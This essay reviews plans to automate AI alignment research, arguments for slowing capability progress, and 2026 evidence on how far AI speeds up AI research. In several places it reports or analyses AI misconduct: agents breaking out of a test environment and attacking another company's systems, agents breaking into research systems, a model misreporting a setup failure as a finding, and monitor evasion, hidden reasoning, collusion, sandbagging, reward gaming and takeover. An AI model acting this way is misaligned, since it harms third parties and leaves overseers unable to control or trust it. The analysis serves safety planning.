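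Other failures are more mundane. Besides the shortages of time and money, which he takes very seriously, AI may have too little material to learn from. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent research and few experts to give feedback, and those experts often disagree about which work is good. Developers may also neglect the tedious work of adapting a general model to alignment research.

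Research at the level of top human experts might also not be enough, however much of it is done. In that case, Carlsmith thinks the options are to never build superintelligence or to make human researchers more capable before building it, for instance by running detailed simulations of human brains on computers. Automated research might still help by producing evidence that people were in this situation. He supports the plan despite these risks because the alternatives seem no more comforting to him.

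### Starting with today's systems

Carlsmith's argument leaves open whether developers should wait for a model as good as a top researcher. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues against waiting in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). AI systems will be able to help with some safety tasks years before others. If people don't use each system as soon as it can help, they lose the research it would have done and build its successor without the protection of that research. He also thinks a period of three months to three years may largely decide how AI turns out, which would leave little time to prepare once it had begun.

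Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out, making small adjustments. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas. He thought many safety procedures were ready for pipeline automation in 2025, but was much more sceptical that models of the time could automate research. He expects research automation to come in stages, from well-defined half-hour projects with mostly useless ideas to months-long projects with ideas as good as a leading researcher's.

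One of his example projects is a pipeline for building evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers had been using language models to write simple test questions since 2022. Hobbhahn wants AI to build whole simulated environments in which a model can act, using good human-made tests as examples. Later, a group of agents could maintain and work on a million such scenarios around the clock. People would decide which dangers to test for until AI could do that too. An AI can build tests of a model's tendencies even if it is weaker than that model, so this work needn't wait for the strongest systems.

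Another project concerns monitors, which are models or people that review another model's actions or reasoning and flag what looks wrong. Hobbhahn proposes training a monitor model against a second model that keeps trying to get harmless stand-ins for harmful acts past it. The tasks would be complicated, but the forbidden act, such as writing a certain string of text into a file, would be easy to verify afterwards, so nobody would have to judge whether the monitor had been right. Developers would then use the trained monitor on an ordinary model that had never trained against it, which should give them some margin of safety.

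He especially values projects like this because more compute might improve safety further. He suggests a funder test the idea with a grant of $2.5 million: $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments, and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, up to $200,000. If safety improved steadily from run to run, the funder could pay for larger runs. Otherwise, it could end the project or try something else at the same price.

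The order of the work matters too. A model may recognise that it is being tested, so people need ways to detect this before they rely on evaluations. For monitoring, Hobbhahn wants the entire procedure prepared before a new model is ready. Developers would check that the model wasn't hiding its abilities, wouldn't collude with the systems it was meant to watch, and wasn't badly misaligned before they put it to work on safety.

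Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to make nearly all of this preparation obsolete, but he still wants it done because a lead of a few months would let each system help secure the next. A more serious objection, from a reader's reply to his essay, is that automating the experiments but not the theory may start a loop of self-improvement with no framework that will still hold for superintelligence. That danger is greatest for work that also makes models more capable, and the objection is much weaker when applied to building monitors.

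### Would a capable enough system already be too dangerous?

An AI system that could solve alignment would know a lot about how models acquire goals and how people look for bad ones. Critics argue that it would therefore notice if its own goals differed from its developers', and would know how to hide the difference. Transformer's article calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people would need an aligned system before they could safely use one to solve alignment.

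Critics and defenders disagree partly over how much alignment the plan requires. Some critics think it requires a system whose values match humanity's and would stay that way however powerful it became. Defenders think it requires only a system about as able as top experts that reliably tries to do the research people ask for, including the parts they can't easily check. They expect this to be much easier to achieve. The critics reply that nobody knows how to give any AI system, weak or strong, a chosen set of goals, so it may not be much easier.

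Carlsmith also questions whether an AI has to be a dangerous agent to be a good researcher. A system working on one interpretability problem may not need long-term goals or much knowledge of its wider situation. This hope is reasonable for narrow projects, but less reasonable for the months-long, loosely defined ones that Hobbhahn expects at the end of his sequence.

The case also depends on how quickly capabilities grow. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* responds to a passage in which the philosopher Will MacAskill expects a period when people can use vast amounts of AI labour to align each next generation of models. No single system has to solve everything if progress is that gradual, but if capabilities jump, developers may go straight from systems too weak to help to systems too dangerous to use.

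Even if there is a safe period, people may not be able to tell when they are in it. Transformer asked alignment researchers how they test whether a model is ready to do safety research. They knew of no public benchmark and no agreement on what would count as good enough. Until there is such a standard, the objection is a good reason to limit automated research to work that people can check and to restrict what the systems can do, but it gives much less reason to avoid the narrow pipelines that weaker models can already run.

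### Would companies in a race use their best systems for safety?

Critics such as Michael Dickens expect AI companies to put most of their AI researchers on capability research, as they already do with human researchers. The leading company will probably have a rival a few months behind it, so it will still be able to use competition as an excuse to continue. According to Stanciuc, Coxon described this pressure from the inside, saying that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can see the dangers but carry on because they think a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

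A company might not have to put most of its AI labour into safety. If it always gave safety 5% of its researchers, human or AI, the safety workforce would grow as fast as the capability workforce. Safety research might speed up more than capability research if a lack of compute held it back less. But a constant share only helps safety research keep pace if the share was large enough to begin with. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic is not clearly on track now, the same share of a much larger workforce could leave it just as far behind.

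AI companies will pay for some of the work for commercial reasons. Their business customers want models that are truthful and follow instructions, and the companies can't automate their own research if models cheat at it. They therefore have good reason to improve their checks until the products sell and the experiments run. They have less reason to pay for checks that could catch a model deliberately sabotaging safety research, since such sabotage might never lose them a customer.

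Hobbhahn's kind of preparation makes this choice easier. A safety team with its procedures ready can use a new model on the day it arrives, so the company doesn't have to start a new programme in the middle of a race. Groups outside the companies can also build pipelines with publicly available models and donated compute, although they won't have the most advanced internal systems.

None of this would make a company keep a promise it wanted to break. The Superalignment pledge was easy to break because nobody had defined it and nobody outside OpenAI could check it. A better pledge would commit a fixed share of the company's current compute and AI labour to safety, with an outside body checking the figures every quarter.

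The critics are probably right about what companies will do if left alone, but that is a poor reason to stop automating safety research. Capability research would be automated anyway, leaving human safety researchers further behind. The objection is much stronger against companies that use the plan to justify going faster. Carlsmith recognises this danger and says that restraint would still be badly needed even if automation succeeded, because a frantic burst of alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

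## The case for slowing capability research

Some researchers doubt that adding people or AI labour can make safety research fast enough, so they want to slow the capability loop itself. Most of them also support adding people and AI labour, but expect less from it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) counts capability restraint as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge the risk of a further step. Restraint can partly make up for slow progress in safety, because people who can't yet make a system safe can still avoid the danger by not building it, as long as they know they aren't ready.

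### Why faster safety research may not be enough

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Simon Lermen, 2026) begins by estimating how much text automated researchers would produce. Ten thousand of them, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, would generate around a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time can read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth as much, so they would need AI systems to summarise the rest.

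The head of a large company doesn't read everything the staff write, but can rely on managers whose motives are fairly easy to understand. Lermen points out that an AI summariser would have to be reliable and aligned, and alignment research is still trying to produce such a system. People also tend to check less carefully once a machine has been right several times in a row.

He adds that the step from human-level to strongly superhuman AI could be short, leaving little time to study one system and apply the lessons to the next. He also expects automation to help capability research more than alignment research. A failure might also be permanent, because although a developer whose model misbehaves today can go back to an earlier model, retrain it or pause, a strongly superhuman model might be able to prevent all three.

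The worry about time depends on fast progress, and Lermen's simple growth model assumes that AI overcomes slow experiments and diminishing returns. The worry about volume holds even if each generation is only slightly better than the last, because ten thousand agents would still write far more than people could read.

### Pachocki's essay

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

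Pachocki thinks the basic difficulty is getting a model to behave well in situations its training never covered. Developers mainly use two methods, and he considers both fragile. The first is to reward a model for following written principles. This works well on average, but it failed in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. The second is to train a model on examples of good behaviour and hope that the behaviour carries over. But if developers then train the model hard on very difficult goals, it may learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever gets results.

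Nobody has a theory that predicts how a model will generalise, so developers have to watch what it does. OpenAI's main method is to monitor the model's written reasoning. It tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

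He would make the safety policies that companies now set for themselves widely mandatory, and auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He would also direct automated research towards alignment, so he sees slowing down and automating safety research as parts of one plan.

On the same day, OpenAI published a separate account of how AI was speeding up its research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds Pachocki's position somewhat contradictory, because Pachocki also says that defending against dangerous AI is the best argument for training smarter models quickly. Pachocki admits that OpenAI is steering its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't think greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice. Those views are compatible, since a company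 can want everyone to slow down without wanting to be the only one that does. This is why Pachocki asks for rules as well as voluntary restraint.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave a more urgent warning that November, shortly after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a lecture in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

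Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he expects a takeover in more than 30% of the cases where developers race and reach superintelligence within the year.

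These are one expert's judgements, and others disagree sharply. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, although that is a narrower claim than saying AI couldn't take control.

Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms "right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He doesn't want to wait because he thinks the companies are too easy to steal from. If one of them built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, somebody could steal the model or the methods behind it and continue the work. The company might then feel unable to stop even if it saw its models going wrong. He therefore wants the pause to last until companies can protect their models and research secrets.

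He doesn't expect people to solve alignment during that pause. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. That is close to the plan for automated alignment research, except that he wants people to be able to slow the process down.

### What a month of delay buys

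In the example with 200 human safety researchers, the value of a delay depends heavily on its timing. Before AI can automate research, an extra month adds 17 researcher-years of safety work. After automation, 500 AI copies also work on safety at ten times human speed, so pausing capability research for a month adds another 417 researcher-years if the company keeps those copies running. If the company had given safety only 1% of its AI labour instead of 5%, the copies would add only 83.

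| Kind of work | Gain from a month before automation | Gain from a month after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible among many researchers | 17 researcher-years | 417 researcher-years |
| A strict sequence of insights | 1 month of thought | 10 months of thought |
| Waiting on outside events | 1 month | 1 month |

A later pause also holds back more capability progress. In the simple model with r = 1.5, the first doubling of software takes six months, so a one-month pause postpones a sixth of a doubling. After five doublings, the next one takes less than two months, and the same pause postpones about half of it.

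On these figures, people should save the slowdown for later, unless they need the time for something like a treaty. But the figures hold only if developers still trust the AIs doing their research. If a company stops capability research because its models have begun to sabotage it, the company may also have to switch off the copies working on safety, in which case the month is again worth 17 researcher-years.

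A later pause may also be impossible, as Christiano fears. Suppose that a month spent on security now raises the chance of a six-month pause later from 20% to 30%. That adds an average of 0.6 months of later delay, worth 250 researcher-years, which is far more than the 17 that people gain directly. An early slowdown may therefore do the most good by making a later one more likely.

Slowing down early helps little if researchers have nothing relevant to study. For this reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical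 levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Stopping software research for a year may delay dangerous systems by less than a year, because companies can keep buying chips. If a company's chips double every year, it can run twice as many AI researchers after a year's pause as when it stopped. If doubling the researchers doubles the speed of research, work that would have taken twelve months takes about seven, and the company finishes about seven months late instead of twelve. With Davidson and Houlden's median value for p, 0.3, extra researchers help less, and the company finishes about ten months late.

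### Slowing in practice

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 20 July the company switched off a service that its training runs relied on, because AI agents had broken into its research systems. It later restarted part of the training with stronger security, but kept reinforcement learning on hold for two weeks for the newest models it planned to release.

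In August, tests suggested that OpenAI's Astra model could have advanced hacking abilities, and the company added further restrictions. The following week it gave Astra-class models about 59% less computing power and other models about 17% more, which made up for most of the cut. If Astra-class models had been using a quarter of the chips, for example, total use would have fallen by only 2%. The restrictions may have made Astra less dangerous to work on, but they probably did little to slow OpenAI's overall research.

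Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. Under his September plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

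Governments have so far asked for less. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

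The proposed SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go further and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reported that it was only a discussion draft and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is anywhere near right, the law could easily come too late.

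Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous AI advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Under their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, people could keep using today's safe applications.

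### Would less careful rivals gain?

Decker argues that companies need a lead over their competitors to act safely, because safety requires spending money on monitoring and accepting delays. If the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

A pause by one company also has a limited effect. If a company six months ahead of a careless rival stops by itself, the frontier stands still for at most six months before the rival starts to advance it. By then the company has used up its whole lead, and it might have done more good by using that lead after AI research was automated. This assumes that the rival keeps up its speed. If it makes much of its progress by copying the leader, it will slow down too.

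The blogger Scott Alexander takes a similar view in *Against SURA*, an essay criticising the strategy "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). If neither happens, he wants careful companies to be free to build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as possible and use the lead to make it safer.

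Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that this is the same plan as that of people who just want their own side to win, since both groups conclude that the good side should accelerate. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, though he notes that Alexander still supports a global pause.

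A company's lead over its rivals makes AI safer only if the company eventually slows down to use it, and a close rival will probably still give it an excuse not to. Decker and Alexander argue well against relying on one company to pause alone, but their case for trusting a company to use its lead for safety without a prior commitment is weak.

Others fear that a slowdown could go too far. Katja Grace (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026) answers that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little. She thinks that if AI is as useful as people hope, society is unlikely to stop developing it and then forget to start again. Her comparison seems right for a delay of a few years, although even that could seriously harm people with diseases that AI might help cure.

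### Could anyone check?

OpenAI's August restrictions show why a promise to slow down is hard to verify. An inspector who looked only at Astra would have seen a steep drop in computing power, although the company's total probably changed very little. The inspector couldn't have learned from either figure whether researchers had found a better algorithm, which is the kind of progress Christiano most wants to stop.

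Amodei proposes that outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators could see research plans and training methods that counting chips would not reveal. Anthropic has committed to this arrangement, but it works only if a company or government is willing to let evaluators in, and Amodei acknowledges that it would be difficult to check whether authoritarian states were complying.

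Even if inspectors can check the pace, somebody has to set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. A company in the lead could benefit from limits that make it harder for others to catch up. That is a good reason to give the decision to a public body, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

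### Does safety research need stronger models?

Researchers can't test some safety methods until the models those methods are meant for exist. Pachocki says concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI itself. Monitoring written reasoning, for example, became possible only after developers built models that reason in writing. He also doubts that people will soon have a good theory of how models generalise unless more powerful AI helps them develop it.

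His case for defence adds some urgency, because AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers and he expects people to need powerful aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. But he also describes a short period for using the best available models to secure critical systems. Defenders can do that work while the training of stronger models slows down, and the slowdown would give them more time to finish.

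A pause at one level of capability becomes less useful over time because researchers eventually need stronger models to study. They may learn a great deal from a new model in the first few months and much less in the second year. Developers could therefore wait until researchers understood each model's main dangers, then build a somewhat stronger one. The need for stronger models doesn't justify building the next one before anyone has properly studied the last. This approach is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a permanent halt.

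### Dividing effort between alignment and slowing down

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an earlier essay by Grace, criticized a double standard in which people meet huge obstacles in technical alignment with huge efforts but treat obstacles to slowing AI as reasons not to try. In November 2026, Seth Herd and cousin_it posted *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* on the forum LessWrong. They had exchanged statements privately and revised them in reply to each other until both were content to publish.

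cousin_it argues that activism to slow AI deserves more support than it gets, because AI companies move faster than society can respond. Ralph Nader, the American campaigner for car safety, helped make cars safer without working on car technology. cousin_it would therefore move some money from alignment to activism. Herd thinks the answer depends on the particular project, and offers simple mathematical models with a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates.

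The choice between research and campaigning for a slowdown can depend heavily on the project, as the numbers used above show. If one of the 200 safety researchers gives up three years of research to campaign, the field breaks even if the campaign delays the deadline by 0.18 months, or about five and a half days, because everyone else gains that time too. A 1% chance of an 18-month delay would also be enough. If the delay came after automation, with AI doing the work of 5,000 safety researchers, the field would break even with a delay of about five hours. But a campaign can also fail completely or provoke a backlash, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate those chances.

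Another question in the exchange is whether some alignment work does more harm than good. If it hides the signs of misalignment, the public sees fewer alarming incidents and companies become less cautious. But holding the work back until the last minute so that those incidents can happen would be extremely reckless. Another suggestion is that ideally fewer than 5% of the alignment staff at AI companies would resign in public protest, because only the optimists would remain if everyone who was worried left. Resignations would ideally be more common among capability researchers.

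By the end of their discussion, Herd and cousin_it had convinced each other on many points. They concluded that people should work urgently on both alignment and slowing down, and on better models for choosing between them. Herd's first priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. If they do, money spent on alignment now buys more safety. If they don't, success with current models could give companies false confidence, and the case for slowing down becomes much stronger.

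## How fast the feedback loop is starting

How much AI already speeds up AI research affects how much time a slowdown needs to provide and how soon automated safety research needs to be ready. For years, people had to guess this speed-up mostly from benchmarks. In 2026, OpenAI published figures on what its researchers do with AI agents, and an outside evaluator estimated the overall speed-up at Anthropic. Agents clearly do far more research work than they did at the start of the year, but how much this speeds up progress is much less clear.

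### What OpenAI has measured

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in the research organisation worked. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent per person running day and night. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, reads the figure as a measure of how much work people hand to agents, not of how many researchers the agents replace. An agent that spends an hour on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one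 that spends an hour finding a bug.

Spending has grown even faster. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI's follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A fourfold rise in two or three months roughly fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But customer prices are probably well above what the computation costs OpenAI, and a switch to a more expensive model raises the figure even if the agents do no more work.

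OpenAI grouped coding agents' tasks by how long they would take a person and had an AI classifier judge whether the agents had succeeded. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

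The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Better serving code would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but so would better training methods, so this weakness alone wouldn't stop the algorithmic feedback loop.

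People still steer much of the longer work. In the six months before the September report, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers delegate some parts of research much more than others. In January they mainly used agents to write code for research and infrastructure. By August they had increased every kind of use, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

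Some of the help AI gives researchers removes real obstacles. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

### Why more activity may not mean faster progress

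Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. They give it to an agent, spend 15 minutes checking the result, and do the task themselves if the agent has failed. With OpenAI's success rates, the averages come out like this:

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 2.6 hours | 1.2 times |
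| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 1.9 hours | 1.6 times |
| 25% (serving code) | 2.5 hours | 1.2 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 0.9 hours | 3.4 times |

The 15 minutes for checking is an invented figure, and the average time depends heavily on it. If checking takes an hour and a half, a researcher whose agent succeeds 46% of the time spends 3.1 hours on average and would do better without the agent. A company that wants faster research therefore has a reason to check less as well as to build better agents.

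Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they learn what agents are good at and hand over more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. Suppose monitoring grows from a tenth of delegated tasks to half, and serving code makes up the rest. At the success rates in the table, overall success would rise from 30% to 52%. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most at OpenAI between January and August, so some of the measured gain could come from a change in which tasks were delegated. The measured gain can also be too small, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

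The September success rates leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If the 46% figure also leaves them out, and three in ten tasks had unclear outcomes, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, where agents tend to do worse, so the lower half of that range seems more likely.

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any other month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. Use of agents had increased, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments anyway.

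OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with these measures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time and slow down the rest of the work. Even so, many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. They are probably right, but we can't work out the size of the speedup from the published figures.

### Testing agents on a research group's own work

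Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took a more demanding approach and tried to automate its own jobs. In February, Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, gave AI his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October, in which Epoch gave six leading models work it does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch graded the results against the list of requirements it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task.

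The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may have met the easier requirements, so they could be less than 65% of the way to doing the job.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code worked and the analysis was presumably competent, but the conclusion was wrong because the agent hadn't checked whether its own setup had caused the result. Models were good at suggesting promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run.

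Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to fix these problems by having a model review its own drafts.

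The result is less negative than it looks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had dropped a simple charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks as soon as models can do them, models will keep failing the tasks that remain. The best score also rose by 17 points between the two rounds, in about three weeks, though changes in the tasks or the grading could explain some or all of the rise.

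OpenAI's 46% and Epoch's failing grades are compatible because they measure different kinds of work. A researcher who asks an agent to fix a bug or watch a training run is giving it one well-defined task. An Epoch employee has to decide what is worth finding out, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and explain the result. Agents can speed up research a good deal by doing only the narrow tasks, but they would have to do the employee's work too for the feedback loop to run without people.

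### A speed-up at Anthropic

In the most direct estimate of the pace of progress, METR judged in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

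We get that number by assuming that AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation applied to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. The 80% is also a guess, and if the true share were 40%, AI would contribute a factor of only 1.3.

Progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to the feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, when AI agents were doing little research. A company that finds a good new training method may move fast for a while whether people or AI found it, so two fast quarters at one company are weak evidence of the loop.

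If the estimate of 1.7 is right, though, it is a big change. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress by this much is far harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that doubling the research workforce makes software progress only 1.2 times as fast, so a speed-up of 1.7 would take nearly six times as much research labour. A sixfold gain seems high given OpenAI's success rates, even allowing for experiments that nobody would have had time to run without agents. But Anthropic's agents may be more useful than OpenAI's. The gain needed may also be well below sixfold, because people who work faster duplicate less effort than extra people do.

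A speed-up of this size matters for safety even if it never grows. In the earlier example, safety research starts four doublings ahead and adds one every six months. A frontier moving at a constant 1.7 times that pace would catch up in about 34 months.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought their forecasts forward sharply because of METR's estimate. By their definition, AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected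 the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They used several methods to get there:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff think AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
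| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste means skill at choosing experiments and judging what they show. Most of these methods ignore the further speed-up that automation itself would bring, so their dates are too late if the feedback loop is strong. The group's own model includes this speed-up.

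The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all project a recent burst of progress forward and several use the same few figures from METR or Anthropic. The February date is the least certain. Before November, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speed-up by that month. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means discarding nearly all of them and relying on the fastest few. If METR's estimate is too high, these are the wrong runs to keep. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

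The February forecast also tends to assume that AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Epoch's tests in October and November make it hard to believe that the public models were that good, though the companies may have had better ones in-house.

The group's earlier forecasts give some idea of how stable the new ones are. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027, which was then the group's most likely single year, although their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised the 65% figure to about 75%.

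In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but replaced their main forecasting method. They had been extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length, if any, would amount to an automated coder. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

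By November the group put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in July it had found measurable progress running behind. Both can be true, because the July comparison is mostly about what AI can do and the November one is about how much it helps with research. If both are, AI has begun to speed up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed. METR's estimate could also be too high. A forecast that moves by a year or more on one new report may well move again, so people preparing for automated research would be unwise to plan around any single date.

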